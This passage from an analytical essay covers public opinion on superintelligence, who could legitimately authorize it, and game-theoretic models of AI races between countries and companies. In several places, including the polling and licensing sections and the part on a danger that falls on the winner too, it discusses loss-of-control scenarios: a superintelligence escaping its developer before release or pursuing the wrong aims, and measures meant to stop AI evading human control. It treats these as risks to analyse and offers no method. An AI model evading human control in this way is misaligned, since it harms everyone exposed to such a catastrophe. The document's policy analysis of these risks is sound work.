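Lovely and Torres both predict that the public would reject the project if it had the chance. The best-known evidence comes from a poll that the Future of Life Institute released alongside its statement. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and reported the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The margin of error was 2.2 points. Sixty-four percent thought that superhuman AI should wait until it was shown to be safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That total includes 30 percent who chose "never", so only about a third chose to wait for proof.

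Few respondents can have had a settled opinion on superhuman AI, so the survey first described it. It defined this as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and mentioned the benefits that supporters expect and the extreme risks that critics fear. It also stated that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. Respondents then rated reasons for and against building it. They seem to have agreed with most of what the survey presented, since a majority found each reason good. For instance, 66 percent thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, and 59 percent thought competing with other countries was a good reason to build it.

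Campaigners have read more into the poll than it can support. In the Future of Life Institute's announcement, its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Only 5 percent wanted developers to build it as quickly as possible, but the other 95 percent included people who had no clear view and roughly one in ten who were happy for companies to develop it through normal business processes, which is more or less how companies are racing to build it now.

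In later polling, support for a ban on more powerful AI depended on the alternative offered. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June, recruited through online panels that people choose to join. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8 percent disagreed. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation, by 63 percent to 17, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban, by 66 to 21.

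These answers are less contradictory than they look, because the proposed standards included guardrails to stop AI from evading human control. Some respondents may have thought such standards would delay superintelligence for as long as necessary. Still, the answers count against Torres's prediction that voters would probably end the whole enterprise. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, likewise found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

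In several polls that weighed AI safety against beating China, voters usually preferred safety. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Respondents could choose careful development without accepting that China might win as a result. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a poll that included this tradeoff. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and the American lead. A majority chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and more Republicans chose them than opposed them.

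Most Americans think it important for their country to lead in AI, but fewer think it highly important. Gallup found that 79 percent think it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, though most would keep safety rules even if they slowed development. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important and another 34 percent called it somewhat important, for a total close to Gallup's. In the September poll that Labow describes, about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

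Pew also found that 36 percent of Americans think China is ahead in developing AI and only 12 percent think the United States is, although the best evidence suggests that the United States leads. Some of the voters who told Change Research that they would risk the American lead may not have believed the United States had one.

Polls can't authorize anything, and respondents to these weren't asked how much risk of losing control they would accept to keep China from getting superintelligence, which a real vote would have to settle. The results do make it harder to treat public silence as consent, but they don't show that people insist on a vote. The third of adults who would allow superhuman AI once it was proven safe might be content for experts to decide when developers had met that condition.

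### Who could give permission

Bryson Gillette also asked who should determine whether and how to develop such systems. International scientific organizations came first, national regulators second and the companies fourth. Scientists are the right people to judge whether a system is safe, but how much risk to accept to cure cancer or beat China isn't a scientific question. Letting scientists settle it because they understand the technology would repeat the expert/boss fallacy.

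National governments have a better claim, and in 2026 the American government began to act on it. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

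Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, so these decisions have some democratic authority that a company's own decision to release a model lacks. But a fair procedure also needs rules that people can know and challenge. Congress created export controls to govern what leaves the country, not to decide which models Americans may use. As of early November, The Information reported, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. An airline can read the safety rules it must meet and appeal if an official misapplies them. An AI company that has to guess at the standard can't do either, and the public can't tell whether officials are protecting it or doing favors. The framework also concerns releases, but a dangerous system could escape its developer's control before release.

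Even a perfect American licensing law would represent only Americans, who are about 4 percent of the people at risk. China's government presents itself as the defender of everyone else. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, states that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and opposes unilateral measures that obstruct them. This directly challenges the view that democracies ought to lead, because if states are legal equals, the United States can't claim a right to superintelligence that it denies to China.

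An equal right to use AI in hospitals and factories doesn't include a right to endanger the whole world, because no state has that right. If American companies need permission from the people they put at risk, so do Chinese ones, and equality could just as well mean that neither may go ahead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly recognizes every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, but most members have promised never to build nuclear weapons. Many of them resent that five countries were allowed to keep theirs, and a rule that let only the current leaders in AI build superintelligence would invite the same resentment. The Chinese initiative also gives rights to states rather than to people, so it doesn't show that Chinese citizens, who can't vote the Communist Party out, have agreed to what the party builds.

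Countries with no frontier developer have the most to complain about, because they would share fully in any catastrophe but have no vote in Washington and very little influence in Beijing. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that the future of AI can't be "left to the whims of a few billionaires" or decided by a few countries. The South African columnist Steven Boykey Sidley quotes him in Daily Maverick's *When did the rest of us consent to AI?* and argues that when a system shapes billions of lives, the public has a legitimate claim on how it is governed. Sidley wants to put the matter to a vote, but admits that he has no idea what the question on the ballot would be.

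Giving each of these countries a veto would let any one government, however small or corrupt, block the rest of the world. Amodei's combination of elected governments avoids that problem but leaves out everyone who lives under a dictatorship, including 1.4 billion people in China who face the same danger as Americans. Including the Chinese government would give those people a representative they never chose. It would probably still be an improvement, because that government at least has reason to care whether its population survives, and an agreement that excluded it could not stop Chinese companies from building what other countries had banned.

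## What the strategic incentives are

A government could accept that it has no right to endanger the rest of the world and build superintelligence anyway, because it wants the benefits or fears that a rival will get there first. Game theory studies choices like this, in which each side's best move depends on what the other side does. It takes the players' values as given, so a model can show that racing serves a country's interests, but not that the country ought to race or deserves to win.

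### Three games

Suppose two countries can each hold back or race, where racing means moving resources from safety to speed. The table shows invented payoffs, with Country 1's first in each pair.

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **Country 1 races** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

If Country 2 holds back, Country 1 gets 60 by doing the same and 66 by racing. If Country 2 races, Country 1 gets 34 by holding back and 50 by racing. Racing is therefore its dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the other side does. The same is true for Country 2, so both race and get 50, although both would get 60 if they held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at RAND, an American research organization.

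The game is a prisoner's dilemma because of the order of its payoffs, not their size. A different order would make it a different game. An outcome is stable if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

| Game | A player's payoffs, best to worst | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race alone, both hold back, both race, hold back alone | Both race |
| Trust dilemma | Both hold back, race alone, both race, hold back alone | Both hold back, or both race |
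| Chicken | Race alone, both hold back, hold back alone, both race | One races and the other gives way |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty that relies only on promises will fail, because each country would break it even if it were certain the other would comply. The treaty has to change the payoffs. In the example, a penalty of more than 6 for racing would remove the temptation to cheat. In a trust dilemma, neither country wants to cheat on a partner that complies, so inspections can largely replace penalties.

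In a game of Chicken, the best reply to a country determined to race is to give way. Each country therefore has a reason to convince the other that it will never stop, perhaps by publicly committing enormous sums. If both make commitments they can't take back, both keep racing, which is the outcome they fear most. To prevent this, the countries need to agree on which of them will give way and avoid irreversible commitments.

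American officials often argue that China will race anyway, so the United States must race too. This is sound advice if the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, but bad advice if it is a game of chicken.

### What decides which game it is

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a model that can produce the payoffs above in their RAND report, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries choose once, at the same time, whether to race or hold back, and exactly one of them gets advanced AI first. Coming first is worth A, and coming second is worth B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the country that holds back comes first with probability x, which is less than half. If either country races, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, war or loss of control.

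The table shows the model's results with A at 100, B at 20, x at 0.3 and c at 10. Racing against a rival that holds back raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent. Since first place is worth 80 more than second, the higher chance is worth 16 before subtracting c, so racing is tempting if c is less than 16. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a trust dilemma if it is less. If c rises from 10 to 30, racing alone is worth only 46, compared with 60 for mutual restraint, so racing is no longer tempting.

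The model shows what would make the real competition a prisoner's dilemma, but not that it is one, despite the report's title. Abraham and colleagues don't estimate whether the danger is large enough to prevent it from being one.

The formula also shows how much trust a trust dilemma requires. In this example, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is greater than 16 divided by c. A country must be at least 53 percent sure that its rival will hold back when c is 30, but only 10 percent sure when c is 160. Inspections can therefore be less reliable when racing is more dangerous.

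This assumes that both countries see the danger the same way. If one puts c at 10 and the other at 30, the first will race whatever the second does, and the second will race because the first does. So one unconcerned government is enough to start a race. By dismissing calls for guardrails, President Trump in effect put c close to zero, and inspections in China would not change his choice.

Chicken rarely arises in RAND's model because the model assumes that a country joining a race adds no harm beyond what its racing rival already causes. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption could be wrong. Suppose one racer causes a harm of 10, but two racers, each pushing the other to cut corners, cause a harm of 40. Mutual racing is then worth only 20 to a country, less than the 34 it gets by holding back alone. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a game of chicken, in which the best response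 to a racing rival is to hold back rather than race.

In a second version of the model, the countries choose again each round until one of them develops advanced AI, and they earn returns in the meantime. Restraint can then last even if a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, as long as it earns them more than racing does in the meantime. With the first table's numbers, holding back must earn a country about 0.7 more per round than racing alone would if advanced AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round, and 6 more if the chance is 50 percent. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while advanced AI looks distant, which is a reason to negotiate early. But better AI models also sell better, so racing may well earn more in the meantime too. A threat to race in return can deter cheating if each side would notice the cheating and cares enough about later rounds.

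### A danger that falls on the winner too

The winner of an ordinary arms race has mostly spent money and risked a war, and its own weapons endanger it only through the enemy's response. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about Roussel and colleagues' paper, explains that loss of control is different because an uncontrolled superintelligence threatens the country that built it as much as anyone else, even if no enemy retaliates. Manhattan Project scientists understood their bomb well enough to calculate that it would not ignite the atmosphere. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence, and a system can be as intelligent as its designers hoped and still pursue the wrong aims.

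Katzke and Futerman use this difference to argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They grant what advocates of racing assume, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and care above all about their own survival. Under those assumptions a race threatens each state with a preventive war, a loss of control or a coup at home, so each would rather that nobody raced. (The numbers in their own payoff table actually make holding back the better choice even against a racing rival, which contradicts their text.)

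They also show how a state that dreads extinction could still race. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will go ahead. But even an imperfect agreement would reverse that decision if it cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent.

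Some people think restraint makes sense only if the risk is enormous. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates, who argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but with AI "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action". A country that abstains therefore has nothing to retaliate with, and Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well over 50 percent.

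The post answers him with a simple model. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If a country builds it alone, it either wins or dooms everyone. Building alone is tempting only if the chance of doom is less than W / (W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad doom would be. So if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, any risk above 10 percent makes the game a trust dilemma. Ash's figure is right only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than winning is good. The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose to the other country, although that affects how much trust each side needs before it will hold back.

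A shared danger deters a country only if holding back reduces that danger. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), David Tan finds a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe enlarges this region because both sides bear it, and so it cancels out when each compares going first with letting the other go first.

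Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, get the opposite result. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. Among the equilibria they mainly study, only racing is possible when the danger is low, both racing and pacing are possible when it is moderate, and only pacing is possible when it is high. The leading firm can lower the risk by pausing, and each firm can see what its rival does and respond. Tan's firms get no such benefit from waiting, because somebody else will deploy anyway. The dispute over whether a shared danger makes racing irrational or makes no difference is mostly about whether one actor's restraint would make anyone safer.

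### When a moratorium serves a country's interests

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be for a moratorium to be in each state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose whether to pause or race. The winner's system is safe if it paused, but has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for both states if it raced. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of C on the same scale. A state that loses without a catastrophe gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. The model's other two variables are the gap between the states' capabilities and the uncertainty about the technology.

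The combinations produce four "worlds":

- **Preemption:** both states race, and this is the only stable outcome.
- **Trust:** both would rather pause together, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- **Safe Harmony:** both find it best to pause.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, and the state behind races to overtake it.

Suppose, in their model, that the states are level, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1). A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. A mutual pause is stable once C reaches about 1.6, so a catastrophe needs to be only somewhat worse than victory is good. But C must be at least 8.9 before a state should pause while its rival races. Pausing alone lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 percent to about 12, because the racing rival will probably win. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are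 in the world of Trust.

Lower stakes make a pause easier. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, a mutual pause is stable from about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has nearly the same effect. Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in the formulas it weakens the link between speed and victory. When the uncertainty is doubled, racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning to only 68 percent.

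A clear lead changes the incentives again. Suppose one state would have an 88 percent chance of winning if both sides made the same choice, with everything else as in the first case. That state should pause once C is above about 1.4, even if the other does not, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The state behind should keep racing until C reaches 3.6. An American official who thinks the United States is well ahead could read this as an argument for slowing down, while a Chinese official who agrees could read it as an argument for speeding up.

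The model assumes that if both states pause, they keep developing AI carefully and one of them eventually wins safely. A ban that lasted until scientists agreed on how to control superintelligence might instead leave both states without the prize for decades, so a government that wanted the prize soon would find such a ban less attractive than the model's thresholds suggest.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm of losing control is rising, which would bring a moratorium closer. They cite open letters, polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the network of national safety institutes. This evidence is weak. The polls mostly measure how likely people think a disaster is, whereas C measures how bad it would be compared with winning, and the model fixes the likelihood at 15 percent. Concern among voters and scientists also doesn't always reach the people who decide.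 Trump rescinded Biden's order as one of his first acts in office. Roussel and colleagues admit that they treat each nation as a single rational actor, but a president may care more about the next election than about a danger that might arrive after it.

### Competition between companies

Companies face the same problem with more players. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays the arrival of advanced AI. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and advanced AI is more likely to end in disaster when it comes.

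When enough firms are competing, each keeps racing even though it expects advanced AI to do it more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that quits would suffer just as much from a catastrophe as one that stays, and would also lose its chance of winning. This could explain why some executives warn that AI might kill everyone while spending billions to build it. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every company relieves each of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

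The policy results are less obvious. Giving every firm more computing power always brings advanced AI sooner. It makes the outcome more dangerous in a crowded market but safer in a market with few firms, because those firms use some of the extra for safety. Cutting off resources can therefore backfire when there are only a few developers. Mergers and a cautious public project can both help. A firm that credibly commits to going slower can lead its rivals to slow down too, which supports part of the case for having a careful company at the frontier. But a company can easily reverse a voluntary delay, so the commitment may not be credible.

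Economists disagree about whether more competitors always increase the danger. Using a model, Polborn (2025) found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors and that additional ones reduce recklessness. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can cause a race to the bottom but can also make firms wait too long, because each would like its rivals to test the technology first. The outcome depends on how much a firm gains by going first compared with learning from its rivals' mistakes.

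Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure two forces that make companies race. Each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and each wants to beat the others. In an illustrative scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on capability research, set to serve the companies' joint interests, would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. Most of the difference comes from the desire to beat rivals, since removing that force first closes more than nine-tenths of the gap. Its share is smaller if the initial risk is lower or if Gan removes the other force first.

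If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partway and the industry gets part of the benefit. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, the accord can lower the risk by improving safety work, but it does not slow the race because each company still gains just as much from going faster.

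### Whether the contest has a finish line

Nearly all these models give a large prize to whoever comes first. In *The AI Race isn't Real*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that no such prize exists. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but they expect competition in AI to continue, with small and temporary rewards for being ahead. In their view, a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission. They argue that anyone who means this by "winning" should say so.

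Their main evidence is how quickly knowledge spreads. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too. In RAND's model, this means the gap between A and B is small, so even a modest danger makes racing a mistake.

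Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last. A few countries have kept their leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, because those depend on factories and on skills that nobody can learn from a paper. AI depends on chips as well as ideas, and America's lead in computing power is much larger than its lead in models. That makes DeepSeek's quick recovery a less reliable guide to the next few years, particularly if the United States blocks distillation and chip smuggling.

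The stronger reply from people who expect a decisive advantage is that superintelligence would end the contest by improving itself. Aschenbrenner, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also quotes, expects treaties to be unstable once superintelligence is close, because either side could gain so much by breaking them. If he is right that a lead of months could be enough, a four-month delay like DeepSeek's would lose the contest, and the first country to build superintelligence could use it to stop others from catching up.

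In May 2026, Arbel and Tokson answered that self-improvement would have to be exponential to produce a lasting lead. They argued that returns in technology usually diminish, and that chips and electricity would eventually limit self-improvement. METR's later estimate of Anthropic's speedup makes self-improvement harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that the leader is extending its lead, because rivals also use AI to speed up their research.

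Even a runaway might not bring domination. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates the claim that some possible AI could give a superpower complete dominance from the claim that the United States could build it soon enough to matter. A much stronger country often still fails to get its way, as the United States did in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite overwhelming advantages. A superintelligence might be a far greater advantage, but advocates of racing seldom explain how the winner would use it to gain control without unacceptable losses.

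Even a decisive advantage wouldn't settle the matter in favor of racing. Katzke and Futerman think that such an advantage would require a sudden leap in ability, because rivals could match or stop gradual progress, and that control is hardest during such a leap. So a leap that makes A large also makes c large, and nobody knows which grows faster. RAND's model treats the two as independent, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limitations.

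### What the evidence can show

Katja Grace, who writes about the risks of AI, has argued for years that people can race even when it isn't in their interest. She compares AI developers to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. People cite the race to justify endangering others and to dismiss negotiation as hopeless, but both arguments require racing to be the best selfish strategy, not just what everyone is doing.

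Game theory supports her argument. Mutual racing is a stable outcome in both a trust dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma, so we can't tell from two countries racing which game they are in, or even whether they have judged their interests correctly. Whether China is racing to superintelligence is a separate factual question.

If a country were convinced that its rival had stopped, it would stop too in a trust dilemma but speed ahead in a prisoner's dilemma. No government has been in that position, so no one has observed this difference. The executives who endorsed a slowdown in September said they were in a trust dilemma, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say so, in the hope that its rivals would believe it.

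It would also be hard to convince anyone. Katzke and Futerman think that satellites could spot the huge data centers that superintelligence would need, and that inspectors could tell such a project from ordinary civilian AI. Satellites can reveal how much computing power a site has, as the study of the Horinger data center showed. But the same chips can serve customers, do safety research or train a more powerful model, so counting them doesn't show what they are used for. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their latest systems, because a company that cheats can build a longer lead before anyone responds. That is a good reason to place outside evaluators inside the companies.

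The numbers in the models come mostly from judgment. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely, and Gan's 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research. Impatience and the shared danger explain less than a tenth of the pressure needed to produce that figure, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. This is a reasonable way to build a scenario, but it can't show that rivalry drives real companies. If executives enjoy building powerful AI, or don't believe in the danger, the effect would appear in the model as competition.

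Some predictions are testable. If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right, a new competitor with a share of the existing chips should lead the other companies to spend a smaller proportion of their resources on safety. If Gan is right, rivals should slow down slightly when one company credibly does. Anthropic's six-week delay is too short to test this, because any response would be indistinguishable from ordinary schedule changes. Economists could measure the response to a longer delay if each company published how it divides its computing power.

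## How a judgment about the rival changes the game

In the RAND model, the analyst chooses the value of coming second. For a real country, that value depends partly on what it thinks of the country that comes first. Americans who wouldn't mind Britain building superintelligence might accept a lot of danger to stop China from building it. So a moral opinion of the rival can change a country's best move, although we can't use game theory to judge whether the opinion is right.

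### Enmity in the Armstrong model

The standard way to model a judgment about a rival comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each has some capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus s, finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

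Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, the value that the team thinks is lost if a rival wins safely. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

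Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that slightly reduces its precautions gains a better chance of winning, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds risk to the races it would have won anyway. These effects balance when s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that exceeds 1, where n is the number of teams and μ is the highest possible capability. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race, so reducing precautions gains little.

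With two teams and μ at 1, the formula gives no risk of disaster when e is 0.5 or less. The risk is one in three at e = 0.75 and one in two at e = 1. With five teams, the risk is 60 percent at e = 0.5.

The danger of enmity is easier to see when all teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2. To overtake it, the second team must choose a safety level at least 0.2 lower than the leader's. This is worth doing only if defeat would reduce the second team's expected payoff by more than 0.2, and that reduction equals the level of enmity, e, times the leader's safety level. The leader can therefore take full precautions if e is 0.2 or less. To stay in front, it has to run a 60 percent risk of disaster at e = 0.5 and an 80 percent risk at e = 1.

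Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same level of enmity, e, but in this case the laggard's fear of losing limits the leader's caution. So if the United States leads, China's view of an American victory may matter more than the American view of a Chinese one. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Whatever the merits of that aim, announcing it gives China a reason to cut corners on safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a similar result with a different model. If the rivals are only moderately adversarial, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

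### More teams and more information

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely if capabilities are either public or completely unknown. If each team knows only its own capability, the effect depends on μ. Extra teams increase the danger when μ is low but can slightly reduce it when μ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to change the number of teams is usually to encourage them to merge.

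The model's surprising result is that knowing teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ at 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know each other's as well. A team that discovers it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and so do two teams that discover they are level. But when enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

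*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the highest score always wins by letting luck play a part. In its model, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead makes victory nearly certain. Otherwise it helps, because a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to take risks. The paper gives the example of the 1950s missile race. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up rather than giving up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

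The information in both models is about capability, not precautions, so these results need not count against letting outside evaluators into AI companies. An evaluator can confirm that a company is keeping its safety commitments without revealing the company's capabilities to its rivals. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which teams need to reach any agreement.

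Under all three assumptions about information, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that greater enmity usually makes states less careful and never makes them more careful. If small leads are decisive, the risk can approach its maximum while enmity is still low. They also describe earlier work by Stafford and colleagues, in which a wide gap between rivals reduces the danger when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. A large American lead might therefore make a mildly hostile rival calmer but a frightened one reckless.

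### Where enmity comes from

Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why enmity might be high. One is an existing rivalry. The United States accepted dangers in building the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first, and presumably would have accepted fewer if the competitor had been Britain. The other is that losing would do great harm. Even bitter enemies have little reason to cut corners on a new fighter jet, because the loser would be only slightly worse off.

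The second source doesn't require ill will, because the prize makes losing bad even for players who like each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyzes a game in which a player who always develops unsafely against a safe opponent can expect a payoff of 121.6, provided no disaster strikes, while the safe opponent gets 5.4. If each player must be either always safe or always unsafe, mutual safety becomes stable only once the chance of disaster reaches about 52 percent.

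*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies Armstrong's measure, e, to companies, where it is easy to find both self-interested and moral reasons to fear a rival's victory. An investor may dread it only because it would make the investor's shares worthless. Musk's fear of what Hassabis would do with AI was a judgment about Hassabis himself. Both raise e in the model. A moral view of the rival can therefore affect the model through e, but a high e doesn't prove that anyone holds such a view.

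### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Two states each choose whether to hold back or race. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both hold back, 25 percent if one races, and 30 percent if both race. A state that races alone always finishes first; otherwise, each has an even chance. As in Armstrong's model, each state values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a catastrophe at 0.

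These assumptions give four payoffs:

- **Both hold back:** 0.9(1 − e/2)
- **Race alone:** 0.75
- **Hold back alone:** 0.75(1 − e)
- **Both race:** 0.7(1 − e/2)

| Enmity (e) | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.855 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.665 | Holding back is always better |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.63 | Trust dilemma |
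| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.525 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The technology and the risks are the same in every row, so the game changes only with how the states view each other's victory. When e is below 1/8, a state should hold back even if its rival races. When e is between 1/8 and 1/3, it should do whatever its rival does, and when e is above 1/3, it should race even if its rival holds back.

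Enmity also matters within the trust dilemma. At e = 0.2, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too, but at e = 0.3 it has to be at least 82 percent sure. A treaty that worked at e = 0.2 might therefore need much better inspections at e = 0.3.

If the risk when both states race is 60 percent instead of 30 percent, mutual racing at e = 0.5 is worth 0.3 to each state, less than the 0.375 it would get from holding back while the other races. The game is then chicken, in which each state wants the other to give way. Once e passes about 0.64, even a 60 percent risk isn't enough to make a state give way, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

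The two states may feel differently about each other. If one has an e of 0.5 and the other 0.2, both will race, just as one unconcerned government is enough to start a race. If the second has an e of 0.1, it will hold back and let the first win. In the game of chicken, a state could gain by pretending to be more hostile than it is, because a rival that expects it to race regardless will give way. Belligerent speeches are therefore poor evidence of a state's real e. In a trust dilemma, the same bluff would start a race that neither side wanted.

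Armstrong's scale can already represent a catastrophe much worse than defeat with a low e, although Roussel and colleagues present this feature of their model as a departure from his. If W is the winner's advantage and C is the harm a catastrophe does, their payoffs convert to his scale with e = W/(1 + C). For two evenly matched states with little uncertainty, their world of Trust covers values of e from about 0.10 to about 0.39, close to the range in the invented example. Making defeat milder has the same effect on the game as making catastrophe worse, because both lower e.

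### What happens to desert

The payoffs in the table don't depend on who deserves to win. A state values its own safe victory at 1 and its rival's at 1 − e, whether or not the winner has earned it. Here e is only the difference the state expects between the two outcomes, judged by its own standards. A belief that the rival is unworthy can therefore matter in two ways.

A rival's past conduct can be evidence about what it would do with advanced AI. A government that jails its critics now would probably use superintelligence to find more of them, so its record is a reason to set e higher. A laboratory that stole a competitor's model has behaved badly, but if it would run the system exactly as the competitor would, the theft doesn't change the expected outcome.

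The belief can also change what the state wants. Suppose a government would put e at 0.25 if it considered only how the rival would govern, but adds 0.1 because it hates to see thieves rewarded. Its total of 0.35 is just over a third, so the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If both governments feel this way, inspections alone can no longer sustain an agreement. Their resentment may be justified, but acting on it raises the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 30 percent and leaves each government worse off, even by its own resentful standards.

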